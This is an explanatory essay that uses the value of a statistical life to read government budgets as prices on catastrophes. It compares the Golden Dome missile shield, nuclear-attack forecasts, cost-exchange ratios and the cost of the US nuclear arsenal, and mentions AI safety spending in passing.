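# Defense and civil defense budgets as a benchmark for spending against catastrophic technological threats

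## How a budget can be read as a price put on a catastrophe

Governments spend money every year on disasters that may never happen, from nuclear attack to engineered plagues, and the sums differ enormously from one danger to the next. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), estimated that a missile shield of the kind President Trump has ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, or an average of $60 billion a year. That is 6,000 times the $10 million a year that goes to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the federal office that tests new AI models for safety, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). People who think advanced AI could kill as many people as a nuclear war will want to know whether that gap is a mistake. It would help to compare both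 budgets by what the government pays, in effect, to lower the risk of one death.

### The value of a statistical life

US regulators already use such a unit, the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the sum they count as the benefit of preventing one expected death. The Consumer Product Safety Commission defined it in the usual way in the Federal Register (2026), as what an individual would pay for a small reduction in the risk of dying. The VSL does not measure what a particular person is worth or what someone would accept in exchange for certain death.

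The word "statistical" in "value of a statistical life" (VSL) refers to the way small reductions in risk add up. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,400 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $14 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, though nobody could say which one. Their VSL is therefore $14 million.

Economists can find out what people would pay by asking them or by watching what they do. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which applies cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, pandemics and AI, Shulman and Thornley point to people buying bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags, and asking for higher pay to service nuclear reactors or fly new planes. US agencies rely mainly on wages, while European agencies tend to prefer surveys. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational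 Health and Safety Risks*, call the extra pay for dangerous work the most enduring measure of how people decide about their own safety. If workers in a dangerous job run an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and earn $1,400 more than comparable workers in a safe one, the VSL again comes to $14 million. The estimate depends heavily on how comparable the workers are, since dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in other ways too.

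The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated online) sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $13.7 million for 2024 and $9.1 million for 2012. The department has kept the same method since 2013 and adjusts the result for prices and real incomes, so the rise does not mean that Americans have become more cautious.

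The department's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with an uncertainty range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. The number depends on convention as well as measurement. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's in some calculations, or $26 million. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages, partly because other agencies use one value and partly because the evidence on children was limited.

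Robinson explains in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* that presidents of both parties have required agencies since 1981 to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations. Robinson's example is a rule on fine particles in the air, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected to avert at least 2,000 deaths in 2032 at a cost of about $590 million that year. The EPA put the benefits at over $22 billion. Dividing the cost by the number of deaths gives at most $295,000 per life saved. Dividing it by a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million shows that the rule would cover its cost if it averted about 42 deaths a year, even with no other health benefits.

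### The two formulas

A catastrophe differs from air pollution in that nobody dies of it in most years. A program against it buys a lower probability, and the expected number of lives saved is the fall in that probability multiplied by the lives at stake. With that change, the two divisions become:

Implied value per life = cost / (fall in probability × lives at stake)

Break-even risk reduction = cost / (lives at stake × VSL)

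An analyst must estimate how much risk the program removes to calculate the implied value per life, but not to calculate the break-even risk reduction. The break-even reduction is the fall in probability at which the program's benefits, valued at the VSL, equal its cost. The analyst can then judge whether the program plausibly reduces the risk by that much. In both formulas, the cost and the probability must cover the same period.

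A hypothetical program costs $10 billion a year and guards against a disaster that would kill 10 million people. At a round $13 million per life, those lives are worth $130 trillion, so the program breaks even if it lowers the annual probability of the disaster by about 1 in 13,000 ($10 billion divided by $130 trillion). Equivalently, the program costs $1,000 a year for each person at risk, which is what someone with a VSL of $13 million would pay to avoid a 1 in 13,000 chance of death. At the Department of Transportation's VSL of $14.2 million, the break-even reduction falls to about 1 in 14,200.

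The implied value per life depends on what the same $10 billion achieves:

| Fall in annual probability | Expected lives saved per year | Implied value per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in 13,000 | about 770 | $13 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | $1 billion |

These are absolute reductions in probability, and no program can remove more risk than exists. If the disaster had an annual probability of 1 in 1,000, the program would have to remove about 8 percent of the risk to break even. If the probability were 1 in 20,000, the program would not be worth its cost even if it eliminated the risk, because at $13 million per life, eliminating it would be worth only $6.5 billion a year. The break-even figure is therefore of little use without an estimate of how likely the disaster is.

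Shulman and Thornley apply the same kind of calculation to real programs. They propose a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade, defined as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population under 9 billion, an American's chance of dying in one is at least 5 in 9. For 330 million Americans, the package would therefore save about 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only at the end, and discount at 7 percent a year, which reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still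 more than the package's expected cost.

With their numbers, the formulas above give a price of about $2.2 million per expected American life saved, before discounting, and a break-even point of roughly 0.06 percentage points over the decade. Counting everyone who would die, not only Americans, gives 5 million expected lives saved at a price of $80,000 each. The price falls by a factor of 27 even though the package and its cost are the same.

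The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit the evidence available today, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They consider this figure conservative, and their own best estimate is five times higher. If the true reduction were only 0.05 points, the package would fail on their most cautious assumptions but still pass with the department's main VSL and a lower discount rate.

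### What the reading assumes

Shulman and Thornley start from a proposal and ask whether it is worth the money. One can also start from what a government already spends to prevent a risk and estimate how much it thinks prevention is worth. This estimate is called a revealed valuation because it comes from spending rather than from what officials say. It applies the method of the wage studies to a government instead of a worker.

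The economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to the Covid-19 pandemic in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He writes that the United States in effect "spent" about 4 percent of GDP, through lower economic activity, on a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. He also notes that at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than GDP per person. Four percent of GDP was therefore less than $4,000 per person. Dividing that by 0.3 percent gives an implied value below $1.4 million per life, a small fraction of the official $10 million.

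But this assumes that giving up that output removed all the risk from the virus. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the implied value is ten times higher, close to the official figure. A budget shows only the cost, so someone who sees a government pay $10 billion a year cannot tell whether its officials value lives very highly or believe that the program works very well. To infer how much officials valued a life, an analyst needs to know how effective they expected the program to be at the time, even if they were wrong. The program's actual effect matters for judging whether it is worth having.

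Reading a budget as a price also assumes that someone chose the sum with the disaster in mind. No legislature voted for the 4 percent. It resulted from businesses closing and customers staying at home, which is why "spent" is in quotation marks. Legislatures do vote on military budgets, but those budgets pay for many things at once. An army may deter a nuclear power, fight small wars abroad and keep factories open in politically important districts. These are joint costs, so no share of them belongs to one purpose alone. One can only ask what the government would have bought anyway. If it would have kept half of the army with no great war to fear, then at most the other half can count as a price put on that war.

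Small budgets are also hard to interpret. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to write the AI testing center into law, told a House committee in June 2026 that it was not yet possible to know exactly how much money the center needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If legislators set a budget without knowing that, the amount may be very weak evidence of how they rate the danger.

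Finally, officials may not weigh risks as the formula does. In the formula, a 1 in 100 chance of 10 million deaths counts the same as 100,000 certain deaths. A government might care far more about the first, because 10 million deaths at once could destroy the state, or far less, because the disaster will probably not come during its term. Some officials do worst-case planning, sizing a program to the most damaging plausible threat and giving no weight to its probability. An analyst can still divide their budget by a probability, but the result will be a number the officials never considered.

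The formula also counts only deaths. Where other losses are large, the same arithmetic can be applied to total damage. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and conclude that cutting the annual chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year. No comparable figure is readily available for a threat like foreign occupation, where the loss of self-government might matter as much as the death toll.

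### Average and marginal effect

Even a correct implied value per life is an average over all the money in a program, whereas a decision about the next dollar depends on its marginal effect, which is how much risk that dollar removes. Suppose that in the invented program the first $1 billion lowers the annual probability by 0.00007 and the other $9 billion lowers it by 0.000007. The program as a whole breaks even at $13 million per life, but the first $1 billion saves lives at about $1.4 million each and the rest at about $129 million each. If the government cut the other $9 billion, it would keep about 91% of the risk reduction.

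The missile shield may contain a split of this kind, since the CBO found that leaving out the space-based interceptors would cut its 20-year cost to $448 billion, as Defense One (2026) reported. Shulman and Thornley's package also contains one, with up to $10 billion going to AI safety and governance and more than $120 billion to a network that would check American waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. They point out that the best parts of the package must do better than the whole. By the same logic, other parts do worse, and the overall result cannot justify those parts.

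Returns sometimes rise as a budget grows. A warning system that covers half a coastline may be nearly useless until someone pays for the other half, and in that case the last dollars do more good than the first. Comparing the average price across dangers is therefore not enough to show where extra money would do the most good. A field with a tiny budget may have cheap opportunities that nobody has taken up, but it may also have few people able to use more money well, in which case the next dollar achieves little however grave the danger.

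### What a government spends and what it should spend

Revealed valuation describes how a country behaved, and it can guide policy only if that behavior was sensible. Jones takes this step cautiously, arguing that because many experts put the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade at 0.3 percent or more, an outlay comparable to the country's pandemic losses "could be worthwhile". The comparison persuades only those who think the country was right to bear those losses. Someone who thinks it overreacted can accept every number and conclude that the pandemic response was too expensive. Jones also builds a model in which spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on AI risk is justified under most of the assumptions tried. Shulman and Thornley need no precedent, because they compare a program's benefits directly with its cost. They argue that the United States is underspending on catastrophes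 by the standard of its own cost-benefit rules.

Those rules can change for reasons unrelated to what the public would pay. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency's reason was that the old comparisons of costs and benefits conveyed more certainty than was warranted. Robinson objects that leaving out uncertain benefits encourages people to treat them as zero. From that month, the agency's published analyses no longer implied a price for a life lost to air pollution, although the public had not become less willing to pay for clean air.

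## Missile defense and the probability of nuclear attack

Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, guards against one kind of disaster, so its budget shows more clearly than a whole army's how much the government would spend to protect against that disaster. The CBO's estimate implies a cost of $60 billion a year. If each life saved is valued at $13 million, the shield would justify that cost by saving an average of about 4,600 Americans a year. Whether it could do so depends on how likely a nuclear attack is and how much of the attack the shield could stop.

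### Seventy years of missile defense

Doubts about missile defense are nearly as old as work on it. Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, argued in 1962 that no amount of money could buy an absolute defense against intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), as the physicist Igor Moric recounts in *Dome of Delusion* (2025). The United States still built Safeguard, a group of nuclear-armed interceptors in North Dakota that protected missile silos rather than cities. The Army shut it down in 1976 after a few months of full operation. By then the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to small defenses.

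In 1983, President Reagan set a far larger aim with his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which was to make nuclear missiles obsolete by destroying them with lasers, particle beams and interceptors, many of them in space. The Clinton administration ended it after ten years and $30 billion, according to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026). Moric writes that even a scaled-down version could not meet its technical requirements, and that the Soviet Union could have beaten it cheaply with extra warheads or decoys.

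After that the goal shrank. The National Missile Defense Act of 1999 called for a defense against "limited" attacks. *Golden Dome* (Lamb and Grego, 2025) describes a long bipartisan consensus that the system should stop a few missiles from a country like North Korea, while the threat of retaliation would deter Russia and China. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the 1972 treaty in 2002. The country now has 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California, designed to collide with warheads in space.

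Lamb and Grego estimate that the US has spent almost $500 billion on ballistic missile defense over 70 years. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, puts the total at more than $450 billion since the 1960s. The larger total averages about $7 billion a year, roughly an eighth of what the CBO's version of Golden Dome would cost per year. Much of the spending is recent. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs these programs, had received about $123 billion by 2016, according to a Government Accountability Office report covered by Defense Daily.

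The ground-based interceptors have a mixed record. According to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, they first hit a target in 1999, in a test where data from the test range helped guide the interceptor. They first hit a target with ICBM range in 2017. Moric puts their success rate at 56 percent in scripted tests and notes that every success against an ICBM target came in daylight. None of the targets could try to evade the interceptor or carry more than one warhead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Damning new report chronicles missile defense slip-ups* describes an older Government Accountability Office review, which found that 20 of the 44 interceptors carried a model of kill vehicle (the part that strikes the warhead) that had succeeded in two of four tests, the latest of them in 2008. The agency has since upgraded some interceptors, and in December 2023 it tested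 one that can engage a missile sooner.

If each miss were independent of the others, four interceptors with a 56 percent success rate aimed at each warhead would stop about 96 percent of warheads, and 44 interceptors would be enough for 11 warheads. But a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next three as well, and Lamb and Grego say that telling warheads from decoys remains an unsolved problem.

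### The design that the CBO priced

Golden Dome abandons the limited aim. Trump's order called for a defense against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any adversary, Russia and China included. The Pentagon had not published a design, so the CBO drew up its own "notional" one from the capabilities that the order lists. It has four layers of interceptors, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* sets out in detail:

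| Layer | Size | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Space-based | 7,800 satellites | Up to 10 ICBMs launched almost together; hypersonic glide vehicles |
| Upper surface | 3 sites with 60 interceptors each | ICBMs |
| Lower surface | 4 sites with 48 interceptors each | ICBMs and hypersonic glide vehicles |
| Regional | 35 sites with shorter-range interceptors | ICBMs, glide vehicles and cruise missiles |

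The CBO's estimate for Golden Dome totals $1.191 trillion over 20 years in 2026 dollars. The space-based layer accounts for $743 billion, or about 60 percent. The CBO attributes this mostly to how the satellites must orbit, in an explanation quoted at length in The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. These satellites would attack a missile in its boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, when its engines burn brightly and it has not yet released warheads or decoys. To reach it in time, an interceptor must already be close, in an orbit 300 to 500 kilometers up. At that height a satellite cannot stay above one place. Two shots at each of 10 missiles would therefore require 20 interceptors within reach at every moment, and thousands more elsewhere in orbit to replace them as they move out of range.

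Thin air at that altitude also drags the satellites down, so each lasts about five years. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000 satellites at $22 million each. Cheaper rockets would not reduce the total cost much, because launch makes up less than 5 percent of the layer's cost at the low price that the CBO assumed.

The CBO's number could still be too low. An American Physical Society study chaired by Lamb found that defending the whole continental United States against 10 solid-fueled North Korean missiles, which burn for only about three minutes, would take about 40,000 orbiting interceptors. Building and launching the first set would cost about $1 trillion. Small changes in how fast the enemy missiles burn, or in how long commanders wait before firing, change the number of interceptors needed several times over.

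The CBO concluded that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm the system despite its cost. The system could "fully engage" an attack from a regional power, or a small one from Russia or China. But DefenseScoop's *CBO estimates Golden Dome-like missile shield could cost $1.2T over 2 decades* quotes the CBO's warning that this "is not the same as 'fully defeat'", since no defense works every time.

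### The Pentagon's $185 billion

The administration's figure is $185 billion, which is the $175 billion that Trump announced in 2025 plus $10 billion for extra space capabilities. The CBO suggested that the Pentagon was planning a smaller system, paying for part of it from other accounts, or both. For example, the military services might buy the interceptors from their ordinary missile budgets. The administration's figure also appears to cover about 10 years instead of 20.

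The gap is much smaller on an annual basis, with the Pentagon's total at about $18.5 billion a year and the CBO's at $60 billion. The CBO's $448 billion version, which has no space-based interceptors, costs about $22 billion a year, so the two estimates would be fairly close if the Pentagon left out the space-based layer. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, told Congress in April 2026 that the interceptors would not go into production if they proved unaffordable. The Space Force has awarded 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to develop them.

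Guetlein rejects the outside estimates, saying that analysts multiply the cost of old systems and are "not estimating what I'm building", Defense One reported. Todd Harrison, a defense budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, instead concludes from the gap in estimates that the administration is not building what the order described, and that $185 billion buys only an incremental improvement on today's defenses. Outsiders can hardly settle the dispute while the design is largely classified. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the CBO's national security director told senators on September 29, 2026 that his office had received its first briefing from the program five days earlier.

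By then, Congress had grown impatient with how the administration was funding the shield. The program received $24.4 billion in 2025 through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion through reconciliation and only $398 million in ordinary appropriations. The House bill included the $398 million but not the $17.1 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Defense Bill Summary*.

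In November, the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee proposed adding $9.4 billion in ordinary funds, just over half the amount requested through reconciliation. It supported the program but wrote that "overreliance on mandatory investments" (the reconciliation money) threatened its success. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the committee also asked for an independent cost estimate within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Neither bill was law in late November. The government was running on a stopgap measure, and the White House was asking Congress to use it to allow $5 billion more for Golden Dome, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*. The program office aims for a first working capability by summer 2028 and the full system in 2035.

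This history makes the appropriations a poor guide to how much Congress values protection from nuclear attack. Congress approved the first $24.4 billion before anyone had published a design or a full cost estimate, and its dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was mostly about which kind of bill should provide the money.

### How likely is a nuclear attack?

Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, so there is little historical data from which to estimate the probability of an attack. Researchers have tried formal models, war games and surveys, all of which have limitations, and some now ask large groups for numerical forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose 169 participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events. Participants made forecasts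 alone, then debated them in teams and could revise them. The median superforecaster gave a 4 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median nuclear expert gave 8 percent. Spread evenly over the period, those are about 0.05 and 0.1 percent a year.

The institute later ran a survey on nuclear risk alone, published with the Open Nuclear Network (2024). The first round had 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. The median participant spent nine hours on the two rounds and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. Participants estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters, or about 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year.

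The fivefold gap between the two groups suggests that their forecasts are highly uncertain. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study of the same kind of forecasting, treats the amount of disagreement as a rough sign of uncertainty. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two, and their accuracy may not carry over to rare events decades away. Experts know more about weapons and crises, but people who think nuclear war is likely may be more inclined to make a career of studying it.

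The historical record gives some reason to doubt the higher figures. A country has used nuclear weapons in war in one of the past 82 years, a rate of about 1.2 percent a year. At that rate, the experts' estimate implies that about one use in five would grow into a war that kills 10 million people, while the superforecasters' estimate implies about one in 25. The rate may also be too high for today, since it comes from 1945, when only one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate. But nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and several crises since 1945 came close enough to war that luck may partly explain why no country has used them again.

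Estimates differ most on human extinction. The tournament's median superforecaster put the chance of extinction through nuclear war at 0.074 percent by 2100, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. Some sceptics put it at less than 1 in a billion a year, by multiplying the chance of a nuclear detonation by the chance that a global food shortage follows and the chance that nobody survives the shortage. Yet their figure for a global food shortage caused by nuclear war is about 0.05 percent a year, much the same as the superforecasters' figure for a war with over 10 million deaths. The chance of a catastrophe on that scale matters far more for a national missile shield than the chance of extinction.

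### What the shield would have to achieve

The table shows how much missile defense would have to reduce the annual probability of an attack to break even, for attacks of three sizes, at $60 billion a year for the CBO's full design and $22.4 billion a year without space-based interceptors.

| American deaths in the attack | Value at $13 million each | Break-even cut, full design | Break-even cut, no space layer |
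|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $13 trillion | 0.46 percentage points (1 in 217) | 0.17 points |
| 10 million | $130 trillion | 0.046 points (1 in 2,170) | 0.017 points |
| 340 million (everyone) | $4,420 trillion | 0.0014 points (1 in 74,000) | 0.0005 points |

The bottom row makes the shield look like a bargain, but it assumes an attack that kills most Americans. Such an attack would have to come from a large arsenal, almost certainly Russia's or China's, and the CBO found that it could overwhelm the shield. That weakens a supporter's otherwise reasonable argument that a program this large must achieve a cut of at least 1 in 74,000, which is small beside the 0.05 to 0.25 percent a year that forecasters gave for a war with more than 10 million deaths.

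The design fits a North Korean attack best. If 10 missiles would kill 1 million people, the shield would have to lower the annual probability of an attack by 0.46 percentage points. The attack would therefore need at least a 9 percent chance of happening within 20 years, even if the shield stopped it completely. That is hard to reconcile with the superforecasters' estimate of only a 1 percent chance, through 2044, of a war with 10 million deaths anywhere in the world, though a smaller attack is more likely than a larger one. If the 10 missiles would kill 10 million people, the shield would have to lower the probability by about 0.9 percentage points over 20 years. This is nearly all of the worldwide risk that the superforecasters estimated and about a fifth of the experts' estimate. Both estimates include wars that would not reach the United States, such as one between India and Pakistan.

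The cost per life saved rises quickly as the probability of attack falls. If the attack had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year and would kill 1 million people, a shield that removed 90 percent of the danger would save 90 lives a year in expectation, at about $670 million each. The 44 existing interceptors already provide some protection against such an attack, so Golden Dome's benefit includes only the additional lives it would save.

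The shield could also intercept a few missiles launched by Russia or China accidentally or without authorization. This is an advantage over deterrence, since the threat of retaliation cannot prevent a mistake. The same break-even figures apply, however, and a launch of one or two missiles would probably be near the top of the table. The shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in by ship, or Poseidon, the nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia says it is developing.

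A shield that was overwhelmed in an all-out war might still stop some of the warheads. If such a war had a 0.05 percent chance each year, the shield would have to save about 9 million people in that war to break even, less than 3 percent of the population. It could conceivably save that many, but the CBO's two wide-area surface layers have 372 interceptors in total, while the attacks that Moric considers range from 500 to 6,000 warheads. An attacker who expected to lose a few hundred warheads could send more to the most important targets.

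Counting losses other than deaths, such as the property and output of a destroyed city or concessions made under nuclear threat, would lower the break-even figures, perhaps by a lot in the smaller cases. It would not change which attacks missile defense can stop.

### The cost-exchange ratio

A missile shield, unlike a defense against asteroids, faces an enemy that can respond to it. The usual measure of this contest is the cost-exchange ratio, which *Cost of space-based laser ballistic missile defense*, a study from the SDI period, defined as the cost of destroying one missile divided by the cost of deploying one more. If the ratio is above 1, the attacker can win by spending less than the defender. In that study, the ratio for orbiting lasers was well above 1, even assuming low prices for the defense and high prices for the offense.

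Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, had turned the same idea into a test for SDI in 1985. A missile defense had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defense had to be cheaper than adding enough offense to defeat it. A system that failed the last condition would give the Soviet Union a reason to build more missiles.

*Forecasting Costs of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense Against a Major Nuclear Strike* (Moric and Kadyshev 2025) applies that condition to planned US interceptors. It favors the defense by assuming a system that works, resists jamming, stops 90 percent of warheads, and has two layers so that it can shoot, check the result and shoot again. It prices a Russian or Chinese ICBM, with its silo and maintenance, at $42 million, a new ground-based interceptor at about $487 million and a ship-based one at $60 million. In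 the best case, where each interceptor hits 90 percent of the time, each ICBM carries five warheads and the defense identifies every decoy, the United States spends $8 for each dollar the attacker spends. In a more realistic case, with two decoys for each warhead and interceptors that hit half the time, it spends about $70. Neither figure includes the cost of sensors or past research.

The space-based layer does much worse by this measure. The CBO's $743 billion would pay for a system that can engage 10 missiles at once. That is about $74 billion per missile, or roughly 1,800 times Moric and Kadyshev's figure of $42 million for an ICBM. This ratio is an average, so the marginal ratio would be lower if each additional missile took fewer new satellites than the last, but Harrison thinks orbital mechanics rules that out. The satellites also do badly on Nitze's condition about survival, since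 China and Russia already have anti-satellite weapons and could use them to open a gap in the constellation before launching their missiles.

Supporters of missile defense have long disputed both the cost estimates and the test. In 1985, the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that falling prices for computers, sensors and space launch were shifting the cost ratio in the defense's favor, while missiles were a mature technology unlikely to get much cheaper. Launch and computing did get much cheaper, but the estimates still favor the attacker by a wide margin. Guetlein now similarly hopes that lasers and AI will lower the cost per kill.

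Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, criticizes the test itself, noting that Nitze tied it to arms control talks with the Soviet Union and that critics at the time suspected him of wanting to trade SDI away. A more basic objection is that a defense can be worth buying even if it costs more than the weapon it is meant to stop. A householder does not refuse a $500 lock because a crowbar costs $20; the decision depends on the value of the things in the house and whether the lock will deter the burglar. Similarly, a rich country can outspend a poor one on every exchange and still come out ahead. At 70 to 1, each new $42 million missile would oblige the United States to spend about $3 billion. It could afford that for dozens of North Korean missiles, but not for thousands of Russian ones. Moric accepts that the country might be able to live with such a ratio against North Korea. The ratio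 is therefore a strong argument against trying to block a major power's missiles, but a weak one against a limited shield.

### Larger arsenals or fewer small attacks

Critics think the shield could make the country less safe. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, argue that space-based interceptors would be expensive and brittle, that Russia and China could easily find countermeasures, and that the system would encourage destabilizing responses. A country that fears losing its ability to retaliate has reason to build more missiles, or other weapons that go around the shield. Moric points to China's hundreds of new silos and its tests of weapons that enter orbit before descending, and to Russia's new delivery systems. He grants that US missile defense is not the only reason for them. China may well have wanted a larger arsenal anyway, so it is hard to say how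 many of the silos it built because of US missile defense.

The CBO wrote that the strategic consequences of the missile defense system were unclear because they would depend on how capable an adversary believed the system to be. Regional powers might build more missiles or better countermeasures, and Russia and China might expand their arsenals even though they could already overwhelm the system.

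Supporters answer that the missile threat is growing with or without an American shield. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) cites the Biden administration's 2022 missile defense review, which also expected the threat to grow over the following decade. Supporters also argue that a limited shield can deter limited attacks. Without a shield, an enemy might fire one or two missiles to shock the United States into backing down, betting that it would not respond with an all-out strike. If the United States has a shield, the enemy must either accept that those missiles will probably fail or fire many more, which makes massive retaliation much more likely. On this view, an enemy's doubt that its missiles will get through is enough to deter an attack.

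The argument is plausible for small attacks, but it does not require satellites. Ground-based interceptors also create doubt, and the CBO's design would have 180 in its upper layer alone, about four times as many as the country has now. At $13 million per life, the space-based layer would be worth its cost only if it saved an expected 2,900 or so lives a year beyond those saved by the rest of the system.

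The calculation that favors the shield in an all-out war would count against it if the shield made such a war more likely. If a cut of 1 in 74,000 in the yearly chance of a war that killed every American would be worth $60 billion, an increase of the same size would do $60 billion of harm each year, on top of the program's cost. None of the forecasting surveys is nearly precise enough to detect a change that small in either direction.

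## The cost of the US nuclear arsenal and the problem of saying what it prevents

The United States has relied far more on the threat of retaliation than on defenses to protect itself from nuclear attack. The weapons behind that threat will cost $946 billion over the ten years to 2034, or about $95 billion a year, according to CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025). That is more than one and a half times what CBO's version of Golden Dome would cost. It is harder to say what the money prevents. Engineers can test whether an interceptor hits its target, but when a threat works, the only result is that a war does not happen. The arsenal also serves several purposes, so not all of its cost can be counted as spending to prevent a nuclear attack.

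### What *Atomic Audit* counted

In September 1951, Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's committee on atomic energy, told the Senate that only three cents of each military dollar since 1945 had gone to atomic weapons. His figure covered the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the bombs, but not the aircraft that would drop them, according to Physics Today's *The Price of Victory in Cold War Is $5.8 Trillion*. A month later, a Defense Department official admitted that there was no itemized record of the weapons program's cost.

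The first thorough count, *Atomic Audit* (Schwartz 1998), came out almost half a century later. Eleven scholars at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, spent four years on it. They went through the budget program by program, partly using a newly declassified Pentagon database of each major defense program's annual cost. They counted spending on research, bombers, missiles and submarines, but also on air defense, secrecy, radioactive waste and compensation for people harmed by weapons production and testing.

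For 1940 through 1996, the total was $5,481 billion in 1996 dollars, according to Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* (1998). That is roughly $11 trillion in today's prices. The total rises to $5,821 billion with the future cost of dismantling old weapons and cleaning up the sites that made them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Nuclear Reckoning* gives the smaller total as about 29 percent of all US military spending in those years. The warheads themselves were a minor expense:

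| What the money bought | Billions of 1996 dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers, missiles, submarines and other means of delivery | 3,241 | 56% |
| Defenses against other countries' nuclear weapons | 937 | 16% |
| Targeting and control | 831 | 14% |
| Building the warheads | 410 | 7% |
| Waste, cleanup, dismantling and other costs | about 400 | 7% |

Much of the gap between McMahon's 3 percent and the Brookings team's 29 percent comes from what each counted, though the arsenal also grew enormously after 1951. The narrow count helped the Eisenhower administration see nuclear weapons as a cheap substitute for soldiers, and the stockpile grew from about 1,400 bombs to more than 24,000 during the administration's eight years. Army war games later suggested that fighting a nuclear-armed enemy would take more troops than an ordinary war, because a single weapon could kill or injure thousands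 of soldiers at once and the Army would need reserves to replace them.

Schwartz (1998), in *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal*, describes the total as a minimum. The largest uncertainty is the cost of the "general purpose forces", the ordinary army, navy and air units, many of which carried nuclear shells, depth charges or bombs during the Cold War. The team assigned 15 percent of the cost of those forces to nuclear weapons, which came to $1.2 trillion, or over a fifth of the total. A share of 20 percent would have added $400 billion. Schwartz suspects that the true share in the 1950s and 1960s was much higher, perhaps close to 50 percent. The Pentagon disputed the team's accounting from the start. When Brookings estimated that nuclear weapons and related programs would cost $35.1 billion in 1998, the Pentagon rejected the figure the same day (Disarmament Diplomacy, *Study Challenges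 US Nuclear Costs*, 1998).

### What the arsenal costs now

The CBO counts more narrowly than the Brookings team did. It leaves out missile defense, the cleanup of old weapons plants, efforts to reduce other countries' arsenals, and any share of the Pentagon's general overhead. Of its $946 billion total, the Pentagon and the Energy Department plan to spend $817 billion, and the other $129 billion is the CBO's allowance for overruns at the rate of past programs. The Brookings team's average of $98 billion a year is in 1996 dollars. In today's prices it would be about $200 billion, about twice the CBO's average of $95 billion.

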